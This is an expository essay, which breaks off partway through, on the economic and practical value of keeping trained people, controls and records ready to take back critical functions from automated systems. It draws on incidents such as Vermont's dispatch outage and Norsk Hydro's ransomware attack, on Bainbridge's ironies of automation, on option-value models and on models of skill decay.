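# Keeping the option to return control to humans when critical functions are automated: what it is worth

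## What it takes for people to take control back

Automation transfers a function that people used to perform to a machine or a program. A human fallback consists of the people and skills, the controls and records, and the employing institutions needed for people to perform that function again when the automated system cannot or should not. A takeover is the return of the function to people. Owners of automated systems either pay to keep a fallback or let it go. The choice matters most for critical functions, where people come to harm if nobody does the work.

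Police in Vermont had to make such a takeover in November 2026. On the night of the 16th the state learned of a possible security threat to Valcour, a dispatch and records system, and by the next morning officials had taken it offline. Most of the state's law enforcement agencies use Valcour to follow an incident from the first call to its resolution, though 911 kept working during the outage, according to Flavin (2026), in *Vermont officials take police dispatch and records system offline*. More than two weeks later, police in Brattleboro were having to record incidents by hand, according to Solsaa (2026), in *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage*. Their chief said that officers responded as quickly as before but knew less about the situation and the people involved, which can make a call more dangerous. The state hoped to have an interim system by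 the end of the year, possibly the one Valcour had replaced, and to train staff in January.

### The four parts of a fallback

The Brattleboro officers still knew how to do police work, and they had a department to send them out. They were short of information, which is one of four parts that a fallback needs. Losing any one of the four can make the other three useless:

- Controls, physical or in software, that act on the process. A trained driver in a car without a steering wheel or pedals is a passenger.
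- Information that people can read without the automated system. At a plant of the aluminium company Norsk Hydro, cut off from its network by hackers, workers on the floor could tell what to make only from paper copies of the orders, as BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes.
- Practised skill. An operator with good instruments and a full set of manual controls, but years out of practice, may make a faulty process worse.
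- An organisation with enough staff and the authority to act. A single expert cannot cover every shift, and a crew that may not overrule the system can only watch it fail.

Norsk Hydro needed all four at a few hours' notice in March 2019, when attackers used ransomware to encrypt files on thousands of its servers and PCs. Production lines stopped at some of its 170 plants, and other sites switched to manual operation (Briggs, 2019, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*). The whole workforce used pen and paper for the first days, and retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to return. The company also had an emergency organisation at head office, in each business area and in the plants, which its head of media relations credited with much of the orderly response. By 5 April, 17 days after the attack, most output was normal or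 close to it, but billing and reporting were delayed (Claims Journal, 2019, *Norsk Hydro’s Production Near Normal after Cyber Attack*). The total damage came to nearly $71 million.

Briggs wrote for Microsoft, whose engineers helped with the recovery, so the account is friendly, and it gives no figures for how well the plants ran by hand. The fallback also seems to have depended partly on luck. The plant that relied on paper orders could print them because it happened to have old computers in storage, and its salespeople, who had nothing else to do, carried the sheets to the machines. Fewer of the retirees would have been able to come with each year that passed.

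### Supervising, stopping and doing the job

Rules for automated systems usually ask for human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines this as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what a system does. Someone could do all of this and still be unable to do the whole job without the system, because supervising a working system, stopping it and doing its work are separate abilities.

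People are often poor supervisors of automated systems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 survey by Green of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can legitimise flawed systems and create a false sense of security. Mitchell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, because users who must approve one request after another eventually stop reading them closely, and the intermediate steps arrive faster than anyone can review. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiments.

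Stopping a system requires much less of people than taking over its work, since it takes only one working control and someone with the authority to use it. Vermont stopped its system overnight, but more than two weeks later it still had no full substitute. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for the human judgement and expertise that an organisation loses by adopting an AI system, and argues that withdrawing the system does not bring them back. The reasoning is plausible, but the paper offers little direct evidence for it. One of its two cases is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned, and Frimpong acknowledges that there is no verified account of how the tool affected recruiters' judgement afterwards. The other, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, is well documented, but the record concerns families' losses, public trust and slow compensation far more than officials'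 skills.

People's ability to stop an automated system also depends on whether they can do its job themselves. An official who suspects that a dispatch system is compromised will find it much easier to switch it off if officers can work without it. If they cannot, leaving the system running may do less harm than stopping it, and the stop control is of little use.

People can take control back only if all four parts of the fallback work when they are needed. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, describe an organisation whose staff review software changes with the help of an automated checker. Under its policy, experienced staff will do the reviewing if the checker fails. Neither the policy nor the staff's good record with the checker running establishes that they can still recognise the errors without it. A fallback that exists in plans or rules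 but would not work if called on is a nominal fallback. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively (Article 14), and that organisations using them assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26). But as Gan and Gan point out, it does not specify how that competence survives once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify it for a period when the AI is unavailable, which leaves room for a nominal fallback.

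### The safe stop

Some systems have a safe stop, a state in which they can halt without serious harm, so nobody has to take over at once. On 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control in the United States, had a technical problem and ordered a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the order as a precaution. The stop lasted about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026), whose sources blamed a network update that led to a crash. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked the failure to AI. Aircraft at the gate could wait, but a plane in flight has no safe stop until it lands.

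The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the same distinction in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on industrial plants and flight decks. She wrote that a system should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. Processes that a person or machine must stabilise instead, such as an aircraft in flight, are harder to handle, and how much people can contribute depends on how quickly they must act. If the process can go several minutes without intervention, an operator has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. With less time, operators can still help a little with responses they can perform without thinking, but these require frequent practice on a realistic simulator. Failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge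 advises against building the process.

A safe stop therefore reduces the need for people to take over, because it gives engineers time to repair the automated system, or managers time to gather people who can work without it. A smaller and slower fallback may then be enough. But even a safe stop can be disruptive, as the ground stop was for thousands of flights. The stop also has to be orderly. Norsk Hydro, which runs heavy machinery, warned that an uncontrolled loss of power could injure people or release emissions. Some functions have no safe stop at all. Vermont could take the dispatch software offline, but its police still had to answer calls.

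### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge's main subject was how a fallback decays under automation without anyone deciding to give it up. She starts with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and inefficient, and so automates everything possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operator must also monitor the automatic system, and take over or call someone more experienced when it goes wrong.

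Before automation, operators kept up their manual control skills through ordinary work. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with very few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Manual skills deteriorate without use, especially the feel for how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent a long time watching an automated plant may perform like an inexperienced operator when taking over. It is then hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a misjudged correction, and every further correction adds to the workload.

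Operators' knowledge also fades without use, because people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching is a weak substitute. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might arrive in the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn, to get a feel for the process. A sudden takeover allows no such preparation. It also tends to come when something is already wrong, so it requires unusual actions and an operator who is more skilled and less busy than average.

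Having people monitor an automated system does not ensure that they can take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, because the computer works faster and weighs more factors than a person can, which is usually why the owner installed it. A good control system may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the system no longer can.

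Bainbridge's last irony is that the automated systems that work best, and rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on operator training, because the work itself provides so little practice. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, where that is not possible, time on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce an unforeseen fault, so she wanted training to concentrate on general strategies. Operators may value the practice for their own reasons. She knew of one plant where they switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was present. She based her argument on studies of plant operators and on cases like that one. She did not measure how quickly skill fades, but later researchers have. Mitchell and colleagues think that the early evidence on AI agents fits her account.

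### Automating a function and giving up its fallback

Once a task is automated, people no longer get practice by doing it, but an owner can still pay for other kinds of practice. Gan and Gan point out that simulations, independent diagnosis or specially designed exercises may replace routine production as a way of keeping people able to check a system's output. An organisation has to test, task by task, whether these substitutes work well enough.

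The owner of a function therefore has to decide whether to automate it and, separately, how much of the fallback, if any, to keep afterwards. Speed, accuracy and lower labour costs come mainly from automating. Giving up the fallback saves only its holding cost, which is the cost per period of keeping it ready, including the output lost while people practise. The owner has to weigh that saving against losing the ability to take the function back later, which economists treat as a real option and can price. The worth of a fallback bears only on the second decision, so someone can fully support automating air traffic control or medical imaging and still think it a mistake to lose the people who can do the work.

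Many owners probably make the second decision without noticing. While people did the job every day, their readiness cost nothing extra and appeared in no budget. After automation, it lapses unless somebody pays to maintain it. In Gan and Gan's model, even managers who foresee the loss of skill may let it happen, because human skill adds less while a better checker is working.

### Grades of irreversibility

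Letting a fallback lapse matters more when the fallback is harder to restore. This difficulty can be measured by rebuild cost, which is the money needed to restore a fallback that an owner has given up, and by rebuild time, which ranges from a day to a generation.

| What has gone | What restoring it takes | Rebuild time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manual switch on equipment that still has the wiring for it | Refitting the switch | About a day | Illustration |
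| A licensed reactor operator's recent practice | Supervised work in the role | 40 hours | US rule, cited by Gan and Gan |
| A working police records and dispatch system | An interim system, then staff training | About six weeks, plus training | Vermont's plan, reported by Solsaa |
| An occupation whose last practitioners have retired | Recreating the teachers, then training their successors | Up to a generation | Inference from a concern in Bainbridge |

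The 40 supervised hours are for American reactor operators who hold a licence but have lost active status by working fewer than seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in a quarter. They do not cover training a new operator from scratch. The Vermont figure is a target for returning a digital tool to officers who never stopped doing police work.

Support for the last row is thinner. Bainbridge wrote in 1983 of "some concern" that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. She gave no count of plants or years, but the mechanism is easy to follow. While the former manual operators are still at work, a company that wants to restore its fallback can have them teach beginners. Once they have gone, it must first find or train teachers, perhaps using manuals written for people who already knew the job. The controls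 and records may be ready long before then, but the company can't use the fallback until the new operators are trained.

How long a fallback can take to rebuild depends on how long the function can stop. A factory that can stay shut for a month without serious loss could give up a fallback that takes a week to restore, and rebuild it when needed. A police force has to answer the next call, so its officers must already be able to work without the software when it fails.

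## How option theory prices the loss of a fallback

An owner who gives up a fallback saves money immediately but may suffer for it later. In a conventional cost-benefit analysis, the owner compares the expected cost of keeping the fallback with that of removing it and chooses the lower. Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974), working on nature conservation, found that this method omits the benefit of waiting for better information when one of the choices is irreversible and such information is on its way. Hanemann (1989) later stated their model more clearly.

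The standard case is a tract of wild land that its owner can develop now, later or never. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) applies the model to a mountain habitat in Mexico where botanists had found a wild relative of maize that might yield a perennial crop. On its partly hypothetical figures, the expected future benefits were $3.1 billion with development and less than $0.8 billion with preservation, but the chance to learn more before deciding was still worth $328 million. Developing at once made sense only if its first-period benefits exceeded those of preservation by at least that amount.

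The reasoning carries over to a human fallback if "development" becomes "removal of the fallback".

### A worked example

Suppose an owner has just automated a function and must decide whether to keep its fallback in each of two periods. The figures are illustrative and in millions of dollars. Keeping the fallback costs 2 per period. Nothing fails in period one, but by its end the owner knows whether the automation is sound (probability 0.8) or failure-prone (0.2). A sound system causes no losses. A failure-prone one causes losses of 22 in period two if there is no fallback, or 5 if people can take over. The owner cannot restore the fallback after removing it, and a dollar counts the same in either period.

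The owner has three plans to choose from:

- Remove the fallback now. There is no holding cost, and the expected loss is 0.2 × 22 = 4.4.
- Keep it in both periods, whatever happens. The cost is 2 + 2 + (0.2 × 5) = 5.
- Keep it for one period and then decide. The owner pays 2 for certain. If the automation is sound, the fallback goes and there is nothing more to pay. If it is failure-prone, the fallback stays, at a further cost of 2 + 5 = 7. The expected total is 2 + (0.2 × 7) = 3.4.

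A conventional analysis compares only the first two plans and recommends removal. The third is cheaper than either.

### The four values and the decision rule

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, provides a notation that shows where the difference comes from. V(1) is the value of carrying out an irreversible project in period one, here removing the fallback, and V(0) is the value of holding off. A superscript shows what the owner expects to be able to do later: *n* means the decision is now or never, *p* means the owner can postpone it but will learn nothing by waiting, and *l* means the owner can postpone it and decide with new information. Costs appear as negative values.

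| What the owner expects | Remove now, V(1) | Keep for now, V(0) |
|---|---|---|
| Now or never (*n*) | −4.4 | −5 |
| Can postpone, learns nothing (*p*) | −4.4 | −5 |
| Can postpone and learns (*l*) | −4.4 | −3.4 |

The middle column never changes, because removing the fallback leaves the owner nothing to decide. In the right-hand column, an owner who learns nothing has to pick one course for period two whether the system is sound or not, while an owner who learns can pick the better course in each case. Vᵖ(0) therefore contains the maximum of the expected values, and Vˡ(0) contains the expected value of the maximum. The second can't be smaller, because an owner can always ignore what they have learned.

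Traeger defines four quantities from these values:

- Net present value (NPV) is Vⁿ(1) − Vⁿ(0), the gain from removing the fallback now compared with never removing it. Here it is 5 − 4.4 = 0.6.
- Quasi-option value (QOV) is Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), the gain from being able to act on later information, given that the fallback is still there. Here it is 5 − 3.4 = 1.6.
- Simple option value (SOV) is Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0), the gain from being free to remove the fallback later even with no new information. Here it is 0, because an owner who reached period two knowing nothing new would keep the fallback, at an expected cost of 3 against 4.4.
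- The Dixit-Pindyck option value (DPOV) is the value of the best plan with waiting and learning, less the value of the best now-or-never plan. Here it is 4.4 − 3.4 = 1.0.

The owner should remove the fallback now only if NPV > QOV + SOV. In the example, 0.6 is less than 1.6, so the owner keeps the fallback for another period and saves the difference of 1.0.

The last of the four values, DPOV, comes from Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 textbook on business investment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that it was equivalent to quasi-option value (QOV), but Traeger credits Mensink and Requate (2005) with showing that the two differ. QOV measures what learning is worth to an owner who has already decided to wait. DPOV also accounts for what that owner could have had by acting at once, which is worth 0.6 in the example. An owner deciding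 how much to spend on finding out whether the system is sound should therefore spend no more than 1.0.

A positive quasi-option value (QOV) is not enough to justify keeping a fallback. If the chance of a failure-prone system is 0.1 instead of 0.2, removing the fallback now costs 2.2, while keeping it and deciding later costs 2.7. NPV is 2.3, which exceeds the sum of QOV (1.5) and SOV (0.3), so removing it now is better, even though an owner who waited would still benefit from learning. The two choices cost the same when the chance is 2/15, or about 13%.

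### Insurance and options

If the owner will learn nothing between the periods, only the first two plans remain, and removal has the lower expected cost, 4.4 against 5. The fallback is then only insurance, for which the owner would pay 4 in holding costs to reduce expected losses by 0.2 × 17 = 3.4. Keeping it would be worthwhile only if the chance of a failure-prone system rose above 4/17, or about 24%.

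The same cover costs less if the owner can learn more and drop the fallback on good news. The owner then pays the first 2 for certain and the second 2 only one time in five, an expected cost of 2.4 for the same reduction of 3.4. Most real fallbacks are probably part insurance and part option, and the case for the option part depends on what the owner expects to find out. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* states that "there is nothing to be gained by delay" when further information cannot resolve the ignorance.

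This condition is hard to meet for systems that rarely fail. Suppose a failure-prone system has one serious failure every 20 years on average, and the owner starts with the same 20% suspicion that the system is failure-prone. A year without a serious failure reduces that suspicion only to about 19%. That is a poor reason to drop the fallback, so the prospect of another such year does little to justify calling the fallback an option. The owner may learn much more from deliberate tests or from failures of similar systems elsewhere.

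### If the takeover might not work

So far we have assumed that people can always limit the loss to 5. Now let *q* be the probability that they succeed, and suppose the loss is the full 22 if they fail. Keeping the fallback and deciding later whether to remove it then has an expected cost of 6.8 − 3.4*q*. This is below 4.4, the cost of removing it at once, only if *q* exceeds 12/17, or about 0.71.

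A fallback that works half the time costs 5.1 in this example, so the owner would do better without it. One that never works costs 6.8, because the owner pays for it in both periods of the bad case and still bears the full loss. In practice, a nominal fallback may cost little to hold because nobody pays for the practice that would make it work. It can still do damage, since an owner who believes it works may automate more than they otherwise would.

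The value of a fallback therefore depends on a number that few owners have measured and that tends to fall as people lose practice. Gan and Gan propose estimating the underlying capability from training records and from tests that require staff to detect errors without the automated checker.

### Rebuilding instead of keeping

Most fallbacks can be at least partly recovered. In the OECD chapter's forest example, farmers who clear a primary forest may still get a secondary one later, though its ecology will differ. Suppose the owner can remove the fallback now and, if the automation proves failure-prone, rebuild it in period two at a cost of *R*. The expected cost is then 0.2 × (*R* + 2 + 5), which is less than 3.4 whenever *R* is below 10.

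Keeping the fallback through period one costs 2 for certain, while giving it up carries a one-in-five chance of paying *R* to rebuild it. More generally, if rebuilding is quick enough, an owner should keep a fallback only when holding it costs less than the cost of rebuilding it multiplied by the chance of needing it.

If *R* is above 15, the owner will not rebuild the fallback, because *R* + 7 is more than the loss of 22. They will put up with a failure-prone system, although they would have returned the work to people if the fallback were still there. Economists call this hysteresis, meaning that a change persists after its cause has gone. The owner removed the fallback because they believed the system was probably sound, and it stays removed after they learn that the system isn't.

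The calculation also assumes that rebuilding finishes before the failures begin. Gan and Gan make a similar point about staff who check automated work, arguing that a promise to retrain them does not count as a reserve.

### Why a fallback can speed automation up

Fisher and Hanemann assume that what people learn does not depend on whether they develop the land in period one, and they call this assumption "very important." For example, botanists can study a wild plant without clearing its habitat. The assumption is doubtful for AI, because some harms may show up only once people use the system widely. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) builds on that idea with a two-period model in which wider adoption in the first period makes society more likely to discover any harm before the second.

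Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, and causes damage of 3 per period if the AI turns out to be harmful, with no discounting. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below one in three. If adoption is reversible, society can adopt fully, learn whether the AI is harmful, and withdraw if necessary, which is worthwhile up to a chance of one in two. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption at the start is best only when the chance is below one in five. Above that level, society should adopt partially at first, or not at all.

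Gans does not model a human fallback, but adopting automation for a critical function is reversible largely because people can take the work back. A working fallback can therefore justify automating sooner and more widely than would be prudent without one, even though spending on human readiness is commonly thought to slow automation. The cost of maintaining the fallback must still be subtracted from the gain.

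A fallback also reduces the harm itself, from a loss of 22 to 5 in the worked example. Gans treats such mitigation as a form of insurance, which makes adoption more attractive in general. But where people learn by using AI, it weakens the case for adopting early in order to learn, because an owner with less to lose from a hidden harm gains less by discovering it early.

Fisher and Hanemann's assumption holds up better for the separate decision to remove the fallback. Removal adds little information because an owner can run the automated system at full scale, and learn from it, while the fallback is still in place. The main exception is that people who quietly correct the system's mistakes can make it look more reliable than it is, so the owner needs a record of how often they step in.

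Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend slow adoption because they assume that society learns about the danger simply as time passes. In their model, a new technology may lead to a disaster, and each sector using it when disaster strikes has some probability of being unable to switch back. In their illustration, that probability is one half, the initial chance that a disaster will ever come is 20%, and the best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. It takes almost 60 years if the technology improves faster, because they assume that its potential damage grows with its capabilities.

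These figures depend heavily on parameters that Acemoglu and Lensman chose for illustration, and they acknowledge that early adoption may itself help people learn. Their condition for adopting is more useful here than their timetable. A sector should adopt once the immediate gain exceeds an expected loss, which is proportional to the probability of being unable to switch back, so halving that probability halves the expected loss. If it were zero, a sector could adopt as soon as the new technology outperformed the old. Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about how people learn, and so about how fast to adopt, but in both models the ability to switch back is a reason to adopt faster.

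Acemoglu and Lensman also show that private firms adopt a new technology too fast when they bear only part of the damage. By the same logic, a firm will give up a fallback too readily if its customers or the public would bear most of the damage from a failed takeover. Their corrective tax is proportional to the probability of being stuck with the technology and to the share of the damage that falls on others, so an owner with a proven fallback would pay less.

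Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, while a regulator worries that the firm will ignore harms to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that changes as evidence comes in. The cap works regardless of how the firm learns, and for a broad class of firms that care too little about harm or gain too much from success.

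Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can scale the technology back down, so their model has no fallback. Their result fits functions for which people have already lost the ability to take over, or could never have kept it. It also suggests that a regulator could remove fallbacks gradually, letting a few operators give theirs up first and raising the number only as results came in, so that most of the industry could still recover from a mistake.

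### Options that nobody exercises

The savings in the worked example depend on the owner making the second decision. An owner who keeps the fallback, learns that the automation is sound and continues paying out of habit ends up with the plan that costs 5. An owner who keeps it for a period and then removes it without looking at the evidence pays 2 + 4.4 = 6.4. Removing it at the start would have cost less in both cases.

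In *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004), Adner and Levinthal gave a similar general warning to business strategists, who had begun to describe almost any staged investment as an option. A series of investments is not an option merely because later choices follow earlier ones. As a firm's explorations open up new possibilities, its decisions about when to abandon a project become less structured, and the option becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary path dependence. Their reply to commentators, *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), contrasted such open-ended experimentation with an investment that gives access to a "prespecified set" of later ones.

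A human fallback is closer to the prespecified kind. People used to perform the function, so they know what it is, and the later choice is whether to take it back. That becomes less true as the automated function changes. If the software now schedules ten times as many deliveries, or offers services that no person ever provided, the old staff and procedures preserve only the ability to do the earlier job. The owner then has to update the fallback or accept that it covers only a reduced service.

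*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) draws three conditions from this literature: a credible right to act, a limit on what the owner can lose, and a meaningful later decision. For a fallback, the right to act means that somebody has the authority to order a takeover and the staff to carry it out. The later decision needs a date and a test, which a plan to keep the night crew "until we feel comfortable" lacks. The owner could instead commit to reviewing the crew in 18 months and disbanding it if the system has passed a specified set of fault trials.

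Tewari's own model concerns firms that can deploy AI now, wait, or run a limited pilot. A pilot beats waiting only if the lasting capability it builds is worth more than it costs. In one illustration, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. But immediate deployment becomes the best choice, at 0.358, if the installed system can absorb 80% of later improvements in AI instead of 20%. These figures are not estimates of real returns. Tewari works for an investment firm focused on AI.

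The model does not include a human fallback, but an owner could apply the same test to removing one. A single site could work without its fallback for a few months while neighbouring sites kept theirs and stood ready to help. The trial would be worthwhile if the improvement in the later decision was worth more than the trial cost. The owner would learn little if the neighbours did all the difficult work, or if nobody recorded what went wrong.

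### Would a cost-minimising owner ever go back?

One objection is that the option to return work to people is worthless because nobody would use it once AI is cheaper. Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) prove a version of this in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*. They compare the cost of giving a task to a person with the cost of giving it to an AI agent, including a charge for the risk each brings. Once the AI agent is cheaper on this measure, an organisation that minimises cost never returns the task to that person.

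The proof needs several assumptions:

- The person's risk-adjusted cost stays fixed.
- The AI's risk-adjusted cost never rises.
- Switching between them costs next to nothing.
- There are no additional constraints, such as a legal minimum of human work.

Banerjee and colleagues write that irreversibility "is not absolute", and that an increase in AI risk, new regulation or better-skilled people could reverse the decision. The second assumption is the important one for a fallback. In the worked example, discovering that the automation is failure-prone suddenly raises its risk-adjusted cost. An owner who was sure that this could never happen would have no use for a fallback.

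The value of a fallback also depends on the assumed cost of switching. If people could take a task back at any time at no cost, there would be no reason to maintain a fallback while AI was doing it. In practice, former staff find other work and lose their skills, which raises the cost of returning to them. An organisation may then stay with AI because it is still the better choice or because going back has become too expensive, and an observer who sees only that nobody has gone back cannot tell which.

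Banerjee and colleagues also find that, if the law requires a minimum share of human work and human work always costs more than automation, a cost-minimising organisation provides exactly that minimum. A regulator who sets the share too low to keep staff competent should not expect employers to provide more.

### How much difference the option value makes

Quasi-option value is hard to measure, though easy to define, and it may matter less than more ordinary considerations. In *Forest Conservation in Costa Rica*, Bulte, van Soest and colleagues studied how much primary forest the country should keep when the forest's future benefits were uncertain. Uncertainty made a substantial difference, but the rising trend in those benefits and payments from other countries that also benefited mattered more.

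According to the OECD chapter, there are too few studies to judge whether this holds generally. The chapter also describes a survey with the opposite result, which asked 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. Respondents implicitly wanted compensation for committing at once, without another year to learn, equal to more than 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement. Neither case involves a human fallback, so they show only that the size of the option value varies widely.

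In the worked example, too, the first decision depends mostly on the ordinary estimates. If a failure without the fallback cost more than 25, keeping the fallback in both periods would beat removing it now, and a conventional analysis would get the first decision right. If a failure cost less than 17, removing the fallback now would be right even with learning. The option value changes the first decision only when the cost is between 17 and 25. The table gives the break-even point for each estimate, with the others held at their original values.

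| Estimate | Value in the example | Keeping, then deciding, is cheapest if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the automation is failure-prone | 0.2 | above about 0.13 |
| Loss without a fallback | 22 | above 17 |
| Loss with a successful takeover | 5 | below 10 |
| Holding cost per period | 2 | below about 2.8 |
| Chance that a takeover succeeds | 1 | above about 0.71 |
| Rebuild cost | Rebuilding is impossible | above 10 |

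An owner with limited time should usually start by estimating the loss from a failure and the chance that humans could take over successfully. Neither estimate requires option theory, and a large error in either can outweigh everything the theory adds.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

The example gives the owner exact probabilities, but for a new AI system there may be none that anyone can defend. The OECD chapter notes that waiting can still be worthwhile under such "pure uncertainty", because it may reveal the probabilities themselves.

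An owner can use a break-even point without knowing the exact chance that a system is failure-prone. With a break-even point of 13%, the fallback is worth keeping whether that chance is 16% or 31%. If everyone involved, including people with no stake in the automation, puts the chance below 5%, the owner can remove the fallback. The decision is difficult when the plausible range runs from well below the break-even point to well above it.

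Planning for the worst case, as some people would then do, is a poor guide to a decision about readiness. The owner could lose 22 by removing the fallback, but at most 9 by keeping it and deciding later, provided that the takeover works. If the takeover might fail, the worst case with the fallback is 26, which is two periods of holding costs plus the full loss, so a strict worst-case rule favours removal even if the takeover would succeed 99 times in 100.

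A better rule is to limit regret, the gap between what the owner pays and what the best choice would have cost in hindsight. Keeping the fallback and then deciding has a regret of 2 if the system is sound, and 4 if it is failure-prone and the takeover fails. Removing the fallback has a regret of 13 if the system is failure-prone and people could have taken over. The rule therefore favours keeping the fallback for now. But it also ignores probabilities, so it would lead to the same choice even if the chance of failure were one in a million. An owner should use it only when the odds are unclear.

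Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive cap protects a regulator who does not know what a firm knows or wants, but the regulator still needs a starting belief about how dangerous the technology is.

An owner can also decide on the fallback in parts, dropping those that take a day to restore and keeping those that take years, such as practised skill and the people able to teach it, until a fixed review date. Before then, the owner can replace some of the guesswork with measurements by running takeover drills and injecting faults into the automated system. If neither testing nor waiting would narrow the range of estimates, the fallback is insurance against a loss of unknown likelihood, and the owner has to judge what it is worth.

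## How human skill fades and how much to keep in reserve

The worked example assumed that the owner either had a fallback or had given it up. That assumption is accurate enough for a control panel, which will still be there next year, but skill fades when nobody uses it, and the chance of a successful takeover falls with it. In the example, keeping the fallback stopped being worthwhile once that chance fell below about 71%, and an owner could pass that point without deciding anything. Most of the cost of keeping a skill-based fallback is therefore the cost of practice, and the owner has to decide how much practice to pay for each year.

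Economists, physicists and computer scientists published a series of models of this problem in 2026. They chose most of the parameter values for illustration, so the models' mechanisms are more trustworthy than their numerical results.

### A leaking stock

Gan and Gan, whose organisation reviews software changes with the help of an automated checker, treat the staff's ability to find errors unaided as a stock that leaks:

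K′ = sK + u

Here K is the staff's unaided capability in this period, K′ is their capability in the next, s is the share that survives each period, and u is what practice and training add. In the main simulation, staff lose 15% of their capability each period. To hold it steady at 2.46, the level at which they find half of all errors without the checker, practice and training must add 0.37 every period. If practice and training stop, staff lose nearly half their capability after four periods.

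### Why a better checker can leave a weaker fallback

In the model, the total evidence about whether a change contains an error is E = 0.25 + K + G, where 0.25 is what people without special training would notice, K is what the staff's expertise adds, and G is what the checker adds. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of sound changes, they detect an error with probability Φ(√E − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

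Each further unit of evidence adds less than the one before. By this formula, a first unit of skill raises detection from 47% to 59% alongside the weakest checker in the simulation, but only from 99.1% to 99.4% alongside the strongest. When the checker is down, the same unit raises detection from 13% to 30%. But the checker is down only a fifth of the time, and the organisation pays for skill all the time. A better checker makes skill less valuable whenever the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less of it.

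Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each has just gone through a long period without interruptions.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected with the checker | At the start of an interruption | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
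| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Each of the three organisations foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from the errors it misses, so none is careless. Over a long history, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. During interruptions, however, it misses more errors, 41.3% against 23.0%.

Most of the danger comes at the beginning of an interruption, because people start rebuilding their skill at once and the improvement takes effect from the next period. A function that can be stopped safely might stay stopped for the first few periods, but otherwise people have to run it during that time with the skill they already have.

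To decide how much skill to hold, an owner needs to know how long a system's outages tend to last, as well as what share of the time it is down. Suppose the checker is down a fifth of the time. If an outage in one period doesn't affect the chance of one in the next, a first unit of skill is worth 2.46 to the organisation with the medium checker, whether or not the checker is working. If outages are rarer but longer, with the same total downtime, that unit is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed.

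The result depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. Gan and Gan prove that it is if either reviewers wrongly flag more than about 2.3% of sound work or the checker alone, with only the baseline evidence, finds at least half of the errors. Some tools instead make expert interpretation more valuable, and improving them could strengthen the case for keeping experts.

### The size of the reserve

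If an organisation starts retraining people only when the checker fails, they will have to make decisions before the training takes effect. The organisation therefore needs a reserve, meaning enough skill at the time of failure to last until help arrives.

Let K* be the capability needed during the interruption, and suppose that training begun when the interruption starts first counts L periods later. Until then the stock only shrinks. After one period it is sK, after two it is s²K, and in the last period before help arrives it is K multiplied by s to the power L − 1. That lowest level still has to be at least K*, so the starting stock must satisfy

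K ≥ K* / s^(L−1)

In Gan and Gan's example, people lose 10% of their skill each period and training takes four periods to take effect. If an organisation needs a capability of 1 and starts with exactly 1, its capability would fall to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729. To still have 1 after those three periods, it has to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

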